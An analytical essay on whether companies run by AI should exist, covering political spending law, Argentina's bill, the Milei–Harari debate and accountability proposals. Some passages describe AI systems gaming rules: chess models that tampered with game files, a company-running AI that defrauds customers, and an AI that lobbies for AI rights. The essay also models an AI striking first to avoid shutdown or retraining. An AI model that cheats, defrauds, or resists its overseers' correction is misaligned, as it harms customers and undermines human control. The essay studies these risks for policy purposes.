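Tom Moore, who devised the legal theory behind Montana's ballot initiative, described it to *Fortune* as "redefinition" rather than regulation. He argues that no case has ever required a state to give corporations the power to spend on politics. Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, replied that a state can't make companies give up constitutional protections in return for incorporation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative*, quotes both men and notes that the Supreme Court struck down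 Montana's previous ban on corporate election spending in 2012. Smith seems more likely to be right, because the new measure would have much the same effect as the old ban, though Moore is correct that his argument is untested.

Opponents of Montana's measure sued in federal court on election night. The state's attorney general has declined to defend it there (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*), and its sponsors have asked to defend it themselves (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). Hawaii's act also faces lawsuits, including one described in Bloomberg Law's *Hawaii Corporate Political Donation Ban Draws Challenge* (2026).

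Either measure would do more to keep an AI-run company out of politics than the state bans on AI personhood, though neither is about AI. The company would lose the power to spend money on politics, and because the AI has no rights of its own, it would have to persuade humans to spend their own money.

### Which constitutional rights corporations have

Courts have decided, one right at a time, which constitutional rights corporations have. Corporations have freedom of speech, due process, equal protection and some protection against unreasonable searches. The government must also compensate them if it takes their property. They can't vote or hold public office, and they have no privilege against self-incrimination. A prosecutor could therefore demand the logs of the AI that runs Ruth's corporation, even if the logs showed the AI planning a crime. Ruth couldn't withhold the corporation's files,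 though she could still refuse to testify against herself.

Some protections depend on the people behind the company. Scherer points out that the Supreme Court has protected closely held corporations, which have few owners, from having to violate the religious beliefs of their owners and managers. The Court based that protection on a statute, not the Constitution. A company without humans has no owners or managers whose beliefs it could invoke.

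A company's right to free speech might also depend on the people in it. In *Citizens United* the Court described corporations as associations of citizens and reasoned that the public benefits from hearing political speech, whoever the speaker is. Ruth's corporation can rely on both arguments if a single shareholder counts as an association. A company without humans could rely only on the benefit to listeners. That may be enough, but no court appears to have decided the question, which Harari treats as settled.

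### A company with a billion dollars

Suppose Ruth's corporation has $1 billion, and its AI sets out to get Congress to pass laws that favour AIs. The corporation has no federal contracts, and Ruth is an American citizen.

| What the corporation might pay for | Is it lawful? | Which human is involved? |
|---|---|---|
| $3,500 to a Senate candidate | No | Ruth also breaks the law if she consents |
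| Repaying Ruth for her own $3,500 gift | No | Ruth, who lent her name to the gift |
| $400 million to a super PAC | Yes | The treasurer, who authorises the super PAC's spending |
| $200 million on its own election adverts | Yes, without coordination | Someone who certifies that the adverts were independent |
| Lobbyists in Washington | Yes | The lobbyists, who must generally register |
| $1 million to a candidate for Virginia's legislature | Yes | The campaign treasurer, who reports the gift |
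| Any sum in return for a senator's vote | No | Whoever makes the deal |

Repaying Ruth is illegal because federal law forbids anyone to make a contribution in another person's name. Without that rule, the corporation could evade the ban on corporate contributions by giving 1,000 employees $3,500 each to donate.

Harari imagines an AI giving billions to politicians "in exchange for expanding AI rights". If the corporation and a senator agreed on such an exchange, it would be bribery, even if the money went through a super PAC. But the AI doesn't need an agreement, because it can find candidates who already favour rights for AIs and pay for adverts that support them and attack their opponents. Other candidates would notice, and some might change their positions without being asked.

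With a billion dollars, the corporation could have paid for about a twelfth of American political advertising in 2026, which TriplePundit puts at a record of nearly $12 billion. It might not have got much for its money, since experts say that such adverts aren't very effective and many of the biggest spenders lost. At least 100 members of the incoming Congress have promised to refuse money from corporate PACs, according to the campaign group End Citizens United, but candidates can't refuse adverts that somebody else has bought.

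## Should the law allow companies with no humans in charge?

In 2026 Argentina's government asked Congress to approve companies that could run without people, then backed away from the plan after criticism. The proposal led to a public argument between Harari and Argentina's president about how to punish a company with nobody to imprison.

### Argentina's proposal

Javier Milei announced the plan in a *Financial Times* article, "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself", on 4 June 2026. RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026) dates the article to 3 June, perhaps because it went online the evening before. The Italian translation of Harari's reply gives 7 June, which must be wrong, since the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and 'unregulated' AI in Argentina* (2026) covered the article on 4 June.

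Milei promised to leave AI unregulated, keep taxes competitive and create "non-human corporations", which AI agents or robots would operate. Humans could hold shares in them but would not have to. These companies would have limited liability, so investors could lose only the money they put in. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, Milei called this a precondition for AI systems that use their own judgement in unpredictable settings. Limited liability normally protects shareholders, but in a company without any, it would presumably protect the people who built the AI or set it running.

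The bill that Milei had sent to Congress in late May was more modest than the article. It would replace the companies law of 1972 and add two new types of company. One is the "automated company", which needs no employees or "human resources" for its ordinary operation, according to the text quoted in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (Pessarini, 2026). This definition removes the need for staff, but not for owners or directors.

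The other form is the DAO, which a blockchain protocol would govern. It comes closer to what Milei described because it could exist without shareholders. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) found that it would still need a human legal representative to sign whatever requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

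Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, defended it before a Senate committee on 24 June. According to Ybarra's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026), he said there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe. Senators were not persuaded, and in August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that the government would amend the bill so that somebody is always responsible for an automated company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concluded that this ruled out companies with no human participation.

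Whether a human must be responsible depends on how the bill is drafted. Bullrich spoke of "physical" people being responsible, but she also said the board would need at least one legal person competent to supervise the automated systems. A legal person can be another company, so one automated company could supervise another unless the amended bill requires the chain of supervision to end with a human.

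The bill was still in committee in late September. On 30 November Milei called Congress into extraordinary session for December. His list of eleven subjects, reproduced in Perfil's *Milei convocó a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026), does not include the companies bill. Argentina's constitution limits an extraordinary session to the subjects the president lists, so the bill will wait until ordinary sessions resume in March 2027 unless Milei adds it.

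### Can a court punish a company that nobody runs?

Harari replied four days later. He agreed with Milei that non-human companies might create enormous wealth, but argued that nobody would be able to restrain them. He wrote that a human chief executive fears bankruptcy as the head of a company, but fears ten years in prison even more as a living creature. An AI chief executive would fear only bankruptcy, and since bankruptcy would be its equivalent of death, Harari expected it to do anything to avoid it.

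He also expected such companies to become experts in legal loopholes. His evidence was a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, in which models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek played chess against a much stronger program. When they were losing, the models often tampered with the game's files to change the result. This is decent evidence that an AI pursuing a goal may ignore the spirit of the rules. It is weaker evidence of how an AI would respond to a penalty, because the models faced none for cheating.

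Harari's third argument was that legal personhood lets a company enter the financial, economic and political systems together. He compared it to a master key, because the company doesn't have to ask separately for the right to own land, hire people or fund campaigns. This describes company law well, although some rules, such as those on political money, are much tighter than he suggests.

He ended by answering Milei, who had praised the Dutch East India Company as the invention that made Amsterdam rich. Harari said that in 1619 the same company burned Jayakarta, in what is now Indonesia, and built Batavia there as the capital of an empire that it ran for its shareholders. He warned that Buenos Aires might become the new Batavia, ruled by non-human companies. But the Dutch company had human directors throughout, and they did not stop it from burning Jayakarta or building an empire. It could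 conquer Jayakarta because the Dutch state had given it the power to wage war, which nobody proposes to give an AI.

Milei published a long reply on Thursday 18 June. Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports that the criticism surprised him because *Sapiens* had praised limited liability as one of "humanity's most ingenious inventions". He pointed out that nobody can jail an ordinary corporation either, and that courts punish it by fining it, seizing its property or dissolving it. He argued that the same penalties should deter an AI agent if it "values its own survival, continuity, or resources". He added that people already exploit loopholes, and no country has abolished corporations for that reason.

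Milei and Harari agree that an AI in charge of a company might fear bankruptcy. Milei thinks the fear would make it careful, and Harari thinks it would make it desperate. Who is right depends partly on how much the company has to lose. Suppose Ruth has left her LLC without members, and it holds $1 million. Its AI could cheat customers out of $3 million, but there is a 40% chance that it would be caught and a court would take everything the company has. If the AI stays honest, the company keeps its $1 million. If it cheats, the company has a 60% chance of ending up with $4 million, which is worth $2.4 million on average, so an AI that cared only about the company's money would cheat.

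A larger fine would make no difference, because the court can't take more than the company has. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. A human manager weighing the same fraud would face the same sums plus a 40% chance of prosecution. In fairness to Milei, prosecutors seldom jail the executives of large companies, so prison may deter less than Harari supposes. A legislature could also require the company to carry insurance or keep a minimum level of capital, which would give it more to lose.

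Another problem with Milei's answer is that dissolving a company does not delete the AI that ran it. Anyone with a copy of the software could put it in charge of a new company the next day, so the threat of dissolution might do little to deter an AI that valued its own survival.

Milei also cited Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, whose robots follow fixed rules, to argue that a sophisticated AI might be more predictable and more risk-averse than a person. The book is an odd choice for this argument because most of its stories are about robots that behave unexpectedly because of their rules, and in the last one, machines have quietly taken over running the world economy.

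### Somebody to hold accountable

Milei's best argument was that autonomous businesses will appear whether or not the law recognises them, and that recognition would let the authorities monitor them, fine them and shut them down. Ezra Klein had made a similar point when he interviewed Harari in May, saying that corporate personhood creates someone to hold accountable. If a company's AI loses a customer's files, the customer can sue the company without first working out which engineer, manager or program was at fault.

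This is true of ordinary companies, but it works for them because they usually have assets worth suing for and people behind them who suffer when the company loses. A company without humans might have the assets but not the people, and recognising it as a company might give a court less reason to look for any. If the law did not recognise an unattended AI business, a judge would have to ask who had set it up and who was receiving the money, whereas recognition would let the judge stop at the company, even if its bank account was empty.

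A March 2026 proposal is meant to keep both the accountability and the people. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the difficulty of identifying which AI did something. AIs have no bodies, and they can copy themselves, split up and disappear. Suppose 500 copies of Ruth's AI are selling storage and one of them defrauds a customer. Punishing that copy would achieve nothing, and the customer may have no way to tell it from the others.

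Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which AIs would run and humans would own. It would hold property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name. The customer would not need to find the right copy, because every copy would act for a particular A-corp, which would pay. The A-corp would always have human owners whom the authorities could identify. Its AIs would also have a reason to keep out any AI likely to waste its money or lose it in a lawsuit, because that money pays for the computing power they need. Over time, the A-corp should behave like a single business with consistent aims, so the threat of damages could influence it.

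An A-corp would be openly run by an AI, and is a more promising model than Milei's. It still has the problem of the $3 million fraud, because human owners with limited liability would lose only their stake. They could also be owners in name only, like the 1,000 powerless members in Bayern's LLC. Identifying the owners is useful mainly if they can stop the AI, or must pay when they don't.

### Would rights for AIs make conflict less likely?

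Two of the same writers had earlier made a more radical argument, about AI personhood itself. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) consider what humans and a powerful AI with different goals would do if the AI had no rights. The humans could switch it off or retrain it whenever they liked. Knowing this, the AI would have a reason to act first, and the humans, knowing that, would have one too.

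Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With made-up numbers, suppose each side gets 3 if both live in peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim 0. Whatever the AI does, the humans do better by attacking, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1 each, although both would have preferred peace.

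Salib and Goldstein argue that the law can make peace between humans and AIs more worthwhile by making trade possible. They would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then do research for a company in return for computing power, and sue if the company didn't provide it. The AI would also need property rights, because the computing power would be of no use if anyone could take it back. Once both sides expect to go on trading, whichever side attacks would lose all the future deals. If peace brings each side 3 every year, two years of peace are worth more than an attack that brings 4 once.

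They are less hopeful about giving AIs only a right not to be switched off. Humans would get nothing in return for respecting that right, so an AI would have little reason to expect them to. Trade gives both sides a reason to keep their word, and it can start with small deals.

The model's point about incentives is valid, but it depends on humans having something worth buying. If AIs could do every job more cheaply, and could seize the power stations and data centres at little risk, they might gain much more from attacking than from trading. The model also treats "the AIs" as one player. Harari worries about a great many AIs using the same rights to become rich and influential without attacking anybody, so he could still hate an outcome that is peaceful in the model.

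The argument gives little support to AI-run companies such as Ruth's corporation, where the AI has no protection from its owner. A company without humans would come closer to giving an AI what Salib and Goldstein want.

### Competition for company registrations

LoPucki, who responded to Bayern's method in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thinks governments may be unable to keep such companies out. Governments earn fees from the companies they register, and they compete for this business by offering convenient rules. A company can also move its registration without moving its offices. If forty-nine states banned companies with no humans in charge, the fiftieth could still earn fees by registering them.

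States compete to register companies. In 2024 Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company's registration from Delaware to Texas, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. Delaware loosened its corporate law the following year, partly to stop other companies leaving. LoPucki adds that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. This became harder to fix in the United States in March 2025, when FinCEN exempted American companies from a rule that would have made them report their owners.

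LoPucki expects companies controlled by software to do best in crime, because they can take risks that a person afraid of prison would avoid. Harari made a similar argument eight years later. Argentina is a partial counterexample to the rest of LoPucki's theory. Its president openly wanted to attract such companies, but the government backed down because of objections at home. However, the theory requires only one jurisdiction to allow them.

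Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (November 2026) proposes rules that would directly require companies to be registered, be controlled by natural persons and make decisions that humans can read. Ruth's corporation is already registered and has a human director, but it might fail the control requirement because she signs whatever the AI puts in front of her. If the law required only a human name, companies would pay people to lend theirs, as already happens with shell companies. A better test would be whether Ruth can see the accounts, stop a payment and dismiss the AI. Readable decisions would help because a director can't supervise an AI whose decisions she can't follow, and a court would struggle to decide whether she had tried.

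### Do AI companies want AI personhood?

Harari told Klein that the companies building AI are pushing "very, very hard" for AI personhood. The public record does not support this, as no leading developer appears to have asked a legislature to make its models legal persons. Argentina's bill came from Sturzenegger, and Pessarini traces the idea to an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has campaigned against AI personhood, arguing in a 2025 essay that companies should build AI "for people; not to be a person".

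Anthropic has gone furthest in taking the interests of AIs seriously. It employs researchers to study its models' welfare and has let some models end abusive conversations. Neither step gives a model any legal standing, and the company could reverse both at any time.

There is better evidence that businesses want to avoid answering for what their AIs do. In 2024 Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong advice about a bereavement fare. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. When a mother sued Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide, the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, but it relied on its users' right to receive speech and did not claim that the chatbot had rights. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept the argument at an early stage of the case.

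Harari says the push to make AIs legal persons is happening in practice, which lobbying records would not show. Companies do release agents that shop, trade and sign up for services, but they would do the same if they only wanted to sell useful agents. The releases are therefore not evidence that anyone wants AIs to be legal persons.

### A foreign company trading in America

Harari asked at Davos whether countries would keep out AI companies formed elsewhere. The United States would usually let them in. If Argentina passes Milei's original plan, for example, an Argentine company without humans could sell cloud storage over the internet to a dentist in Utah.

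American states call any company formed outside the state "foreign", whether it comes from Nevada or Argentina. The Supreme Court held in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839) that a corporation from one state can make binding contracts in another unless the second state's law or policy forbids it. Courts treat companies from other countries in much the same way and apply the law of a company's home country to its internal affairs. An Argentine company would therefore not need a human director merely because American corporations do.

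If it opened an office in Utah, it would have to register with the state and name a local agent to receive legal papers. It probably wouldn't have to do either if it only sold online from abroad. A company that fails to register when required generally can't sue in the state's courts until it does, but its contracts remain valid and the dentist can sue it.

Utah's law against AI personhood probably would not apply to this company or to Ruth's LLC, for the same reason. But if Harari's imagined Qatar had made the AI itself a person, and the AI had signed the contract in its own name, a Utah court could not treat the AI as a party. That might hurt the dentist more than the AI. If the dentist's records disappeared, the dentist could not sue the AI and would have to find a human or company behind it.

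A US state could go further and refuse to deal with any company that no human controls. The US Constitution limits how far a state can obstruct trade with the rest of the country or the world, though a rule that treated local and outside companies alike would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. The United States has also signed treaties with Japan, the Netherlands and others promising to recognise their companies, and a state can't override those treaties.

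Congress has much more power here, since it regulates both interstate and foreign trade. For example, it could require human control of every company that uses an American bank, wherever the company was formed. That would do more than a national ban on AI personhood, and it would not require Argentina or Qatar to agree.

Harari wants a global ban, and an international standard against money laundering already serves as part of one. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the standard, expects its members, including Argentina, to make sure that authorities can find out which natural persons own or control a company. A company with no such person fits badly with that standard, and governments could tighten it without agreeing on whether an AI can be a person. But they would have to trace ownership through every layer of companies. Otherwise the Argentine company could form a Delaware corporation,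 hire a human director for it and sell to the dentist through it.
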